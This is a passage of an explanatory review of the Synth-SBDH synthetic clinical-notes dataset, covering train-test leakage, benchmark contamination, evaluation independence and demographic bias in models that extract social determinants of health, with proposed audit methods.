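*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports that, in controlled experiments, training on reworded copies of test questions raised accuracy on a reasoning benchmark by up to 22 percentage points, while the score on a comparable control benchmark stayed flat. On a programming benchmark, scores also improved on a second set of problems, so the models had learned something more general there. The paper also reports finding reworded copies in the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model whose developers had tried hard to remove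 them.

Finding near-copies in Synth-SBDH would need care because the notes are short. A common method looks for a run of 13 tokens that occurs in both sets, but the average note has fewer than 14 words. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) uses runs of 6 to 13 tokens, which catches more copies but produces more false matches. Even the shorter runs would miss the two notes about rent, whose longest shared run is "cannot pay rent".

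Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, are better suited to detecting paraphrases. *From Amateur to Master* (2025) uses them to find the closest benchmark question for each of about 20,700 generated study texts. Only about 25 had a similarity of 0.8 or more. The same search on Synth-SBDH would probably find far more matches, because GPT-4 wrote both the training and test notes from the same 15 definitions.

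Once researchers have found the near-copies, they can put each group of similar notes entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. They can also keep the existing split and report separate scores for test notes with and without a close match in the training set. If the score is much higher for notes with a match, the overall score is inflated.

The published scores don't suggest extreme leakage. The T5 models reached a macro-F of only about 55 on the expert-reviewed synthetic notes, although this test is hard because it requires exact matches of text spans. The split also doesn't affect the gains on real notes, because those notes come from other collections.

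### Seeds that shape both sets

Splitting the notes differently would not remove the influence of the seeds. Each of the 45 seeds appeared in about 160 prompts, which produced around 3,200 notes before filtering. These notes are spread across the training and test sets. If a seed contains an odd phrase or an unusual labelling rule, a model can learn it from the training notes and score higher on the test notes as a result, even if no other hospital writes or labels that way.

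Proebsting and Poliak found probable examples of such copying. The labels of one model's sentences could be predicted from words such as "someone" and "catch", which both appear in an example in the prompt.

To measure the effect, researchers could generate the training notes from two of the three seeds for each category and the test notes from the third. Ideally, different experts would write the test seeds. The researchers would need a newer model for both sets because the original GPT-4 has been retired. *Linguistic Fidelity and Classification Performance of Large Language Models*, a study of surgical notes written by GPT-4o, warns that newer models may introduce different artefacts, so the result might not apply to the existing Synth-SBDH notes.

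### GPT models tested on GPT sentences

Guevara and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 480 sentences that GPT-3.5 had written. The labelled examples in the prompts were also synthetic. Text in a model's own style may be easier for it to classify, so the scores could be higher than they would be on real notes. The researchers expected worse results on clinical text.

The fine-tuned models scored much higher on the synthetic sentences than on the real ones. The table gives the mean F-score for the six social factors, calculated from the published category scores. The mean excludes the category for sentences without a social factor, which only the real test set had.

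| Task | Fine-tuned model | Trained on synthetic sentences? | Real test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention | FLAN-T5-XXL | Yes | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Adverse mention | FLAN-T5-XL | No | 0.65 | 0.84 |

Both models scored 0.19 higher on the synthetic sentences, although only one had trained on GPT-3.5's writing. This suggests that the synthetic sentences were easier. They state the problem clearly, and without irrelevant sentences there are fewer chances for a false alarm. GPT-3.5 had no obvious advantage on the sentences it had written. Without examples in the prompt, it scored 0.84 for any mention, compared with 0.85 for GPT-4.

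FLAN-T5-XXL has a mean score of 0.85, lower than the 0.92 that Guevara and colleagues report for the same test. Their figure is close to the median of the six scores. GPT-4 with ten examples also has a mean of 0.85, so the fine-tuned model's reported lead disappears on this measure.

A better test would have each model classify sentences written by GPT-3.5, an unrelated language model and clinicians, with the same mix of labels in each set. If GPT models lost more accuracy than other models between GPT-3.5's sentences and the clinicians', they would have an advantage on GPT-written text. Sentences from a second language model are not enough as a control, because different models seem to leave similar clues. Proebsting and Poliak found that classifiers trained on one model's sentences also did well on another's, but much worse on human ones.

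### Test notes seen in pretraining

A language model may also have been trained on the test notes before fine-tuning. MIMIC-III is restricted, but it has been available since 2016 and many researchers have copies. Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out that GPT-4 was trained on it.

GPT-4 didn't label the MIMIC-III notes in the experiments, so any leakage would have to be indirect. GPT-4 might have reproduced phrases from MIMIC-III in its synthetic notes, and RoBERTa might have trained on text that resembles the test notes. Most of the large gain on MIMIC-SBDH came from 18 homeless patients, so even a few copied phrases could matter. There is no direct evidence of this, and GPT-4's tidy sentences don't look much like MIMIC-III notes. A credentialed researcher could check by searching both collections for shared phrases.

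Proebsting and Poliak checked their own data in a similar way. They used Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. GPT-4's sentences had an average similarity of 0.20 with the human sentences for the same prompt and label, so it had not simply copied them. The measure can miss paraphrases, but Proebsting and Poliak also read thousands of examples and found that the content differed.

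For some of the smaller models, the overlap is certain. ClinicalRoBERTa was pretrained on MIMIC-III notes, though without the SBDH labels. This seems to have helped little. When it was fine-tuned on real notes alone, its F-score for housing insecurity was 3.33, and after both stages of training it did no better than the ordinary RoBERTa. Exposure to the notes alone is evidently much less useful to a model than exposure to their labels.

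*Chasing Shadows* (2025) recommends using models whose training data are fully known. This isn't always practical, as the three such models that Proebsting and Poliak tried couldn't write accurate sentences for the task. The paper also recommends checking a model's cut-off date, when its training data end, but this doesn't help with MIMIC-III, which is older than any version of GPT-4. Researchers can also deliberately add test notes to the training data and measure how much the score rises, which gives an idea of how serious a leak could be.

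Testing on private notes is the best safeguard against pretraining leakage. The veterans' notes in VA-SBDH have never been public, so GPT-4 is very unlikely to have been trained on them. Training on synthetic notes still improved RoBERTa's classification of these notes, so leakage can't account for all the gains.

### How independent the Synth-SBDH tests are

VA-SBDH has a different weakness as a test, because the seeds and definitions for Synth-SBDH are based on notes from the same agency. Mitra also led the research on both datasets. Good results on VA-SBDH show that synthetic notes can help at the agency whose notes they were based on, but are weaker evidence that they would help at a children's hospital or a rural clinic.

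If any of the experts' seeds closely follows a note in the VA-SBDH test set, GPT-4 may also have repeated that note's wording in the synthetic training notes, which would be a more direct link between the two sets. Only people with access to the private notes can check this.

The expert-reviewed part of Synth-SBDH is even less independent, because the same two experts, both co-authors of the study, wrote the seeds and reviewed the test labels. If they label every mention of couples counselling as a loss of relationship, which is the rule in one of their seeds, GPT-4 follows the rule, the extraction model learns it from GPT-4, and the experts mark the result as correct. Another hospital's annotators might disagree, but the test score would not reflect this. Two outside experts could measure the effect by labelling a few hundred of the test notes from the definitions alone, without seeing GPT-4's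 labels.

No outside group supplied the labels for any of the three test sets. MIMIC-SBDH is the most independent of them, because its notes come from another hospital and its annotators finished in 2021, before GPT-4 existed. But two of the Synth-SBDH researchers helped create MIMIC-SBDH, and their team converted its categories to fit their own.

### Real notes from another hospital

Testing on another hospital's notes can reveal the combined effect of all these routes, because clues that exist only in the synthetic data no longer help. Yao and colleagues trained models on social histories that GPT-4o-mini had rewritten to mention eviction and related problems. They then tested the models on synthetic notes, real MIMIC notes and published case reports from PubMed Central. One task was to detect any mention of eviction, and the other was to identify its status, such as pending or past.

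| Task | Model | Synthetic | MIMIC | Case reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention (micro-F) | Bio_ClinicalBERT | 0.978 | 0.756 | 0.805 |
| Any mention (micro-F) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.963 | 0.912 | 0.891 |
| Eviction status (macro-F) | Bio_ClinicalBERT | 0.790 | 0.658 | 0.346 |
| Eviction status (macro-F) | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.920 | 0.939 | 0.804 |

The small Bio_ClinicalBERT was slightly better than Qwen at detecting a mention on synthetic notes but 16 points worse on real MIMIC notes. A hospital that relied on the synthetic test would have chosen the wrong model. For eviction status, Qwen did at least as well on MIMIC as on synthetic notes, so training on generated text doesn't always lead to a large drop on real notes.

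The case reports are the more independent test because the synthetic notes were based on MIMIC social histories. The case reports are also longer and mention eviction only in passing, so lower scores on them may be due to harder text as well as leakage. The status test has only 48 case reports.

A drop in score on real notes doesn't reveal its cause, so a hospital would still need masking or a search for copies to find out what to fix. The hospital also needs a comparison with models trained without synthetic data. *Natural language processing for suicidal behavior detection in short Spanish clinical notes* sets out a suitable design. The researchers train models on real notes alone, on real notes with simple changes such as back translation, and on real notes with the full set of synthetic ones. They keep synthetic text out of the validation and test sets, so learning the generator's style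 doesn't raise a model's scores.

Including a small number of real notes in the training data may also reduce the problem. When Yao and colleagues replaced 30% of the synthetic training notes with real case reports, Qwen's micro-F for eviction status on the case reports rose by 0.302. The starting score must have been lower than the 0.824 in their main results, because adding 0.302 to 0.824 gives more than 1, so the gain may be smaller for their best model. A hospital that tries this will create a new leak unless it sets aside its real test notes first.

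## Stereotypes and demographic bias

A model trained on Synth-SBDH may make more mistakes about some groups of patients than about others. This bias could come from GPT-4's assumptions about who has which problem, from the patients that the experts described in the seeds, or from labelling rules that count ordinary facts as problems. Mitra and colleagues warn that synthetic notes may inherit bias from the language model's training data and from the seed examples, but they leave the study of bias to future research. Anyone can download the dataset, but nobody appears to have published an audit of it since.

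### The patients GPT-4 invents

The best evidence on GPT-4 concerns diseases rather than social factors. In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 to describe a patient with one of 18 conditions, including demographic details. For each condition, they ran ten differently worded prompts 100 times each, producing 1,000 patients, and compared the patients' race and gender with US figures for that condition.

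GPT-4 exaggerated real differences in who gets a disease. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry, but GPT-4 made the patient Black in 966 of 1,000 cases and female in 835. Of the rheumatoid arthritis patients whose gender it specified, 97% were women. For diseases that affect men and women about equally, such as colon cancer, it described men more often than women. It generally underrepresented Hispanic and Asian patients, but overrepresented them in cases of hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

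Newer models have not clearly improved. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* (Docking, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which both reason at length before answering. The table counts the conditions for which at least one group's share was off by more than 20 percentage points.

| Model | Race | Gender | Median excess of Black patients (points) |
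|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 14 of 18 | 10 of 18 | 44 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 of 18 | 12 of 18 | 31 |

The GPT-4 figures come from the earlier study, which used slightly different prompts. Both newer models date from early 2025, so the results may not hold for the models a hospital would use today.

In a sample of 20 cases, DeepSeek-R1 justified its choice of patient by reasoning that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, without using any figures. This suggests that the model exaggerates demographic differences because it picks a typical patient each time. If 60% of the people with a disease are women, a woman is a sensible choice for a single example, but making the same choice 1,000 times produces 1,000 women instead of about 600.

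Synth-SBDH may suffer less from this problem. GPT-4 wrote 20 notes per call and had instructions to vary them, so it could also vary the patients. The prompt did not ask for demographic details, and a 14-word note seldom has room for the patient's race. Gender is harder to leave out because of words like "his" and "husband", so stereotypes about men and women are more likely than racial ones.

### Gender and social factors

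Language models associate social factors with gender. In *Investigating Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models via Social Determinants of Health*, Ngo, Bazoge and colleagues (2026) tested nine open-weight models on 958 social histories from a French hospital. They reduced each history to a list of factors and removed clues to gender, for example by replacing "infirmière" (a female nurse) with "infirmier/infirmière". Each model then guessed the patient's gender on a scale from 1 (female) to 7 (male), where 4 meant uncertain.

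Several models guessed "male" more often for patients who drank or smoked. The odds ratios, which compare the odds of a "male" guess with and without the factor, ranged from 1.02 (almost no association) to 3.19. For manual workers, the odds ratio reached 17.64 in one model. Most models also associated homemakers with women. The two general Qwen models rarely guessed a gender.

The researchers' bias score measures how far each guess was from 4, not whether it was correct, so it counts an accurate inference as a stereotype. Some of the nine human volunteers who did the same task on 100 histories made similar guesses. An accurate association can still mislead an extraction model. Even if more men than women drink, a model should not give a man the alcohol label when his note doesn't mention alcohol.

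GPT-4 was not among the nine models, but it makes a similar choice when a note about drinking needs a pronoun. Zack and colleagues provide some evidence on how it judges patients. They gave it eight short cases, changed only the patient's race and gender, and asked it to rate its agreement with various statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). For the statement that the patient was abusing Percocet, an opioid painkiller, the average rating was 2.80 for Black men and 2.20 for Black women. The differences did not always disadvantage minorities, as GPT-4 agreed most strongly that the patient was exaggerating their pain when the patient was a white man. Only five of the 22 questions produced significant differences.

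### The patients in the seeds

Of the 45 seeds, 17 describe men, seven describe women and 21 don't reveal the patient's gender. None mentions race. The genders are also unevenly spread across the categories, as the next table shows. The table includes seeds in which the experts marked the factor as absent.

| Category | Seeds about men | Seeds about women | Gender not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of relationship | 0 | 4 | 0 |
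| Food insecurity | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Financial insecurity | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Job insecurity | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Patient disability | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Housing insecurity | 2 | 2 | 5 |

All four seeds about loss of relationship describe women, but none of the seeds about food, money, work or disability do. This is probably chance, because there are so few seeds, but GPT-4 received the same seeds hundreds of times. About 65% of the prompts contained at least one of the four relationship seeds.

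GPT-4 didn't necessarily reproduce the male majority of the seed notes. Excluding the seeds, five of the example notes that Mitra and colleagues print in their paper identify the patient as a woman, and none as a man. They chose these notes to illustrate labelling, so the proportion may not be typical of the dataset.

The seeds focus on veterans, and none describes a patient who is a child, is pregnant or needs an interpreter. GPT-4 may have written about such patients anyway, since the definition of barriers to care includes communication difficulties. If it rarely did, a model trained on its notes would be more likely to miss these patients' problems than to invent problems for them.

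### Rules that turn ordinary facts into problems

Some labelling rules could produce more errors for some groups than for others, even if GPT-4 had no stereotypes. For example, the rule that counts any mention of relationship counselling as a loss of relationship would mislabel an engaged couple who attend a session before their wedding. Groups that use counselling more often, or whose doctors record it more often, will receive more of these labels.

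The definition of substance abuse affects many more people because it isn't limited to harmful use. A patient who has a glass of wine on Sundays could get the label. In the version of MIMIC-SBDH that Mitra and colleagues used, 547 of the 1,406 test patients (39%) have the label. A hospital using it to find patients for addiction treatment would have to sort through many who don't need treatment.

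Because the violence category doesn't separate victims from perpetrators, a patient who reports racist harassment at work would get the same label as one who threatens a nurse. Members of racial minorities are more likely to get the label for reporting such harassment, and a doctor who reads only the label can't tell whether the patient was a victim or a perpetrator. Combat experience also counts as violence, so veterans at an ordinary hospital would get the same ambiguous label.

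Real datasets can have such rules as well. The one in MIMIC-SBDH about retired patients mainly affects the old.

Test scores don't show these errors when the test labels follow the same rules, so a hospital has to ask whether each label would help the people who will act on it.

### How an association becomes a false label

Suppose GPT-4 writes 400 notes about men and 400 about women, and substance abuse occurs in 160 of the men's notes and 40 of the women's. Even if every label is correct, an extraction model trained on these notes can learn to treat "he" as evidence of substance abuse.

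The model then reads a real note that says the patient "goes to meetings on Tuesdays", which could mean Alcoholics Anonymous or a chess club. Suppose the phrase doubles the odds of substance abuse, and the model labels a patient when the probability exceeds 50%. Suppose also that the hospital has 900 men and 900 women without a substance problem, and that the phrase appears in the notes of 90 in each group.

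| Step | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic notes with substance abuse | 160 | 40 |
| Synthetic notes without it | 240 | 360 |
| Odds from gender alone | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Odds after the phrase about meetings | 1.33 | 0.22 |
| Probability | 57% | 18% |
| Real patients without the problem | 900 | 900 |
| Of these, patients whose notes contain the phrase | 90 | 90 |
| False labels | 90 | 0 |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 0% |

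The model labels all 90 men and none of the women, even though the phrase is the same for both groups. It also misses the women who actually attend Alcoholics Anonymous, which puts women at a further disadvantage.

The association matters most when the text is ambiguous. A clear statement such as "drinks a bottle of vodka a day" would outweigh the patient's gender. Training on real notes in a second stage could weaken the association, or strengthen it if those notes have the same pattern.

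### Error rates for men and women on real notes

Sakib and colleagues found a gap of this kind when they studied models that wrongly reported drug use. They linked the MIMIC-III social histories to each patient's recorded gender. The table gives the false-positive rates for patients who drank or used to drink but had no recorded drug use.

| Model | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, no examples | 53.7% | 71.2% |
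| Llama 3.1 70B, three examples | 36.6% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on real notes | 22.0% | 36.5% |
| Qwen 72B, three examples | 68.3% | 60.6% |

The study also covers smokers, non-drinkers, non-smokers and patients who both smoked and drank. Across these groups and the four models, men had the higher rate in 16 of 20 comparisons, and three of the four exceptions involve Qwen.

The percentages match a small group of 41 women and 104 men, so the 15-point gap for the fine-tuned model has a margin of error of about 16 points. The 20 comparisons reuse the same patients, so they are not independent. The researchers didn't change the gender in a note and run the model again, so they didn't rule out other differences between the notes. The notes about men may have described heavier drinking, for example.

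The fine-tuned model was trained only on real notes, so a gap between men and women does not prove that synthetic data caused it. To isolate the effect of Synth-SBDH, researchers would have to compare the gap in a model trained only on real notes with the gap in the same model trained first on synthetic notes and then on real ones.

Asking Llama 3.1 70B to reason step by step lowered its false-positive rate for drinkers from 48.3% to 33.8%. The study doesn't report whether this also narrowed the gap between men and women.

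### The demographic-swap test

Guevara and colleagues tested whether demographic words change a model's answer. They had GPT-4 add a race or ethnicity and a gender to sentences written by GPT-3.5, for example changing "widower" to "Hispanic widower". After checking the new sentences by hand, they ran each model on both versions and counted how often its labels changed. Since race and gender don't affect whether a sentence mentions a social factor, an ideal model would give both versions the same labels.

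| Task | Sentences | Changed by fine-tuned model | Changed by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any mention | 419 | 14.3% | 21.5% |
| Adverse mention | 253 | 9.9% | 18.2% |

The fine-tuned models were more stable than ChatGPT, with p-values of 0.007 and 0.005 for the two differences. ChatGPT changed its labels more often when the added gender was female than when it was male, but only for any-mention labels. It was least stable on sentences about social support, where 27 of 48 labels changed. Human annotators also find this category hard, so a small change in wording may be enough to change the label in a doubtful case.

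The percentages count added and removed labels together. If adding "Black" makes a model remove a housing label from ten sentences and add one to ten others, the percentage is the same as if the model had added one to 20 sentences. Only the 20 additions would produce more housing labels for Black patients.

The test also had no neutral comparison, such as inserting "left-handed person" instead of "Asian woman". GPT-4 might have changed a sentence's rhythm or word order when it inserted a demographic term, and some labels might have changed just as often with a neutral term. The difference between ChatGPT and the fine-tuned models may therefore partly reflect how sensitive they are to any rewording.

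The racial and ethnic groups were too small to compare reliably. Each had between 84 and 113 sentences, so a change rate of 14% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. Labels changed most often with Hispanic descriptors on one task and Black descriptors on the other, but neither result was statistically significant. All the sentences were synthetic, and the models might react differently to the shorthand of real notes.

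The test also doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic training data. The fine-tuned model for any mention was trained on real and synthetic sentences, while the one for adverse mentions was trained only on real ones. The two models also differ in size and task, so comparing their change rates cannot show whether GPT-3.5's sentences added bias. The researchers had trained versions of each model with and without synthetic sentences, and testing both would have answered the question. They published the sentence pairs, so other researchers can still run this comparison with their own models.

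### How to audit Synth-SBDH

An audit could start by using a program to search the notes for words such as "he", "her", "wife" and "Hispanic", then calculate the share of women in each category. It should compare each share with the share of women in the whole dataset, because an extraction model can learn a stereotype only from a difference between categories. The training set has 624 notes labelled with substance abuse. If half of them reveal the patient's gender, the share of women would have a margin of error of less than six percentage points, small enough to detect a strong stereotype. Words like "husband" need care because they don't always reveal the patient's gender.

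The next step is to swap the words and record the direction of each change. The auditor changes "he" to "she" throughout a note and counts b, the notes that gain a label, and c, the notes that lose one. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired data, then gives:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose the labels change on 40 of 400 notes. If 20 notes gain a label and 20 lose one, the result is 0, which gives no sign that the model favours either gender. If 30 gain a label and 10 lose one, the result is 10, which is strong evidence of bias. The auditor should also make a neutral change to each note, such as replacing "patient" with "client", to measure how often rewording alone changes the labels.

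The audit also needs real notes, because swapping words can't reveal whether the model makes more mistakes about one group in practice. For each category, the auditor compares the groups' false-positive rates and shares of missed cases. To detect a difference between false-positive rates of 5% and 10% with 80% probability, the auditor needs about 430 patients without the factor in each group. The main test set of Guevara and colleagues has 154 patients, of whom eight are Black and one is Hispanic. MIMIC-SBDH is large enough to compare false-positive rates for men and women, but its test set has only 18 homeless patients, too few to compare missed cases of homelessness.

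Auditors should report results for each category, because biases in opposite directions can cancel out. Zack and colleagues found that the patient's race or gender affected how highly GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis in seven of 19 cases, but no group did worse in every case.

*Benchmark to Audit LLM Generated Clinical Notes for Disparities* presents a related tool for auditing the summaries that language models write after a patient's visit. These summaries go into the patient's record, so a biased sentence can do harm directly. In Synth-SBDH, a biased sentence matters only if it changes what a model learns, so a test of the trained model has to follow any audit of the text.

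### Stigmatising words and false labels

The label "substance abuse" can be insulting even when it is accurate, because it suggests blame, and many clinicians now prefer "substance use". Synth-SBDH uses the older term as a category name, and the experts used it in several seeds. Software built on the dataset would put the word "abuse" in the record of a patient who only smokes. A hospital can easily avoid this by renaming the category, and ideally by separating use from harmful use.

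Wording in the notes and rationales is harder to fix. In one seed, a hungry man "took about $60 worth of food", but the experts justified the food insecurity label by writing that he "stole food". A small model trained to write rationales could learn to make the same change. "Denies", as in "denies alcohol", is standard in medical notes, but it can imply that the patient isn't telling the truth. An extraction model has to handle the word because clinicians use it, but the rationales don't need to include it.

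The harm from a false label depends on the category. If a model wrongly reports a housing problem, a social worker may make an unnecessary phone call. If it wrongly reports drug use, as GPT-4 did for prescribed opioids, a doctor could doubt the patient's account of pain or withhold a painkiller. Sakib and colleagues list stigma, discrimination, worse care and loss of trust in the software as possible consequences, but they measured only how often the models made the error.

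When software copies a false label such as "substance abuse" into a coded field, the next doctor may never read the sentence in the note that would have corrected it. A hospital can reduce this risk by displaying the original words next to each label, having a person confirm sensitive labels, and letting patients ask for corrections. It can also set a higher cut-off for substance abuse and violence than for housing, but it will then miss more real cases.

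### The case for balanced synthetic notes

Synthetic notes could also make a model fairer, because real notes cover some groups poorly. Of the 462 patients whose notes Guevara and colleagues used for training, 24 were Black and eight were Hispanic. Real notes also reflect their writers' judgement. Fairfax and Wilder (2026), in *Race and gender disparities in mental health documentation in primary care*, point out that software for extracting information from notes doesn't account for bias in how clinicians write them. Their experiment uses videos of patients to study how the content and quality of the resulting notes differ by the patient's race and gender.

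A hospital can choose the mix of patients in its synthetic notes, which it can't easily do with its past patients. Suppose that, in the invented example about meetings, GPT-4 had written 100 notes with substance abuse and 300 without it for each gender. The odds of substance abuse would start at 0.33 for both men and women and rise to 0.67 after the phrase, which is a probability of 40%. The model would then not label either group as having substance abuse.

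An extraction model should base its labels on what the note says about the patient's life, so its training notes should have the same share of men and women in every category, even if the real shares differ. Zack and colleagues instead wanted patients to match the real frequency of each disease, which is right for teaching medical students.

A vague instruction is unlikely to achieve this. When Zack's team told GPT-4 to avoid bias, it produced too many women and Black patients for every disease, and telling it to consider how common the disease was in each group made little difference. Giving the model specific groups seems to work better. For the demographic-swap test, GPT-4 chose from a list of four racial or ethnic groups, and the checked sentences included 113 with white, 106 with Asian, 97 with Hispanic and 84 with Black patients. A program that picks the group before each call to the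 model would give the hospital even more control.

The hospital may not need a language model to balance gender. A program could copy each note, change "he" to "she" or the reverse, and keep the labels. Gender would then not predict any label in the synthetic set. The hospital would have to make the copies after removing duplicates, because the filter used for Synth-SBDH would otherwise discard most of them.

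Mitra and colleagues also suggest that carefully generated data could correct biases in real records, but they didn't test this. Nobody seems to have compared error rates by group for models trained with and without balanced synthetic notes about social factors. Any benefit might disappear if a hospital then trained the model on real notes with the original biases. Balanced training also can't recover what clinicians never wrote down. If a doctor asks white patients about their housing but not Black patients, the model will find fewer housing problems among Black patients, even if it interprets both groups' notes equally accurately.
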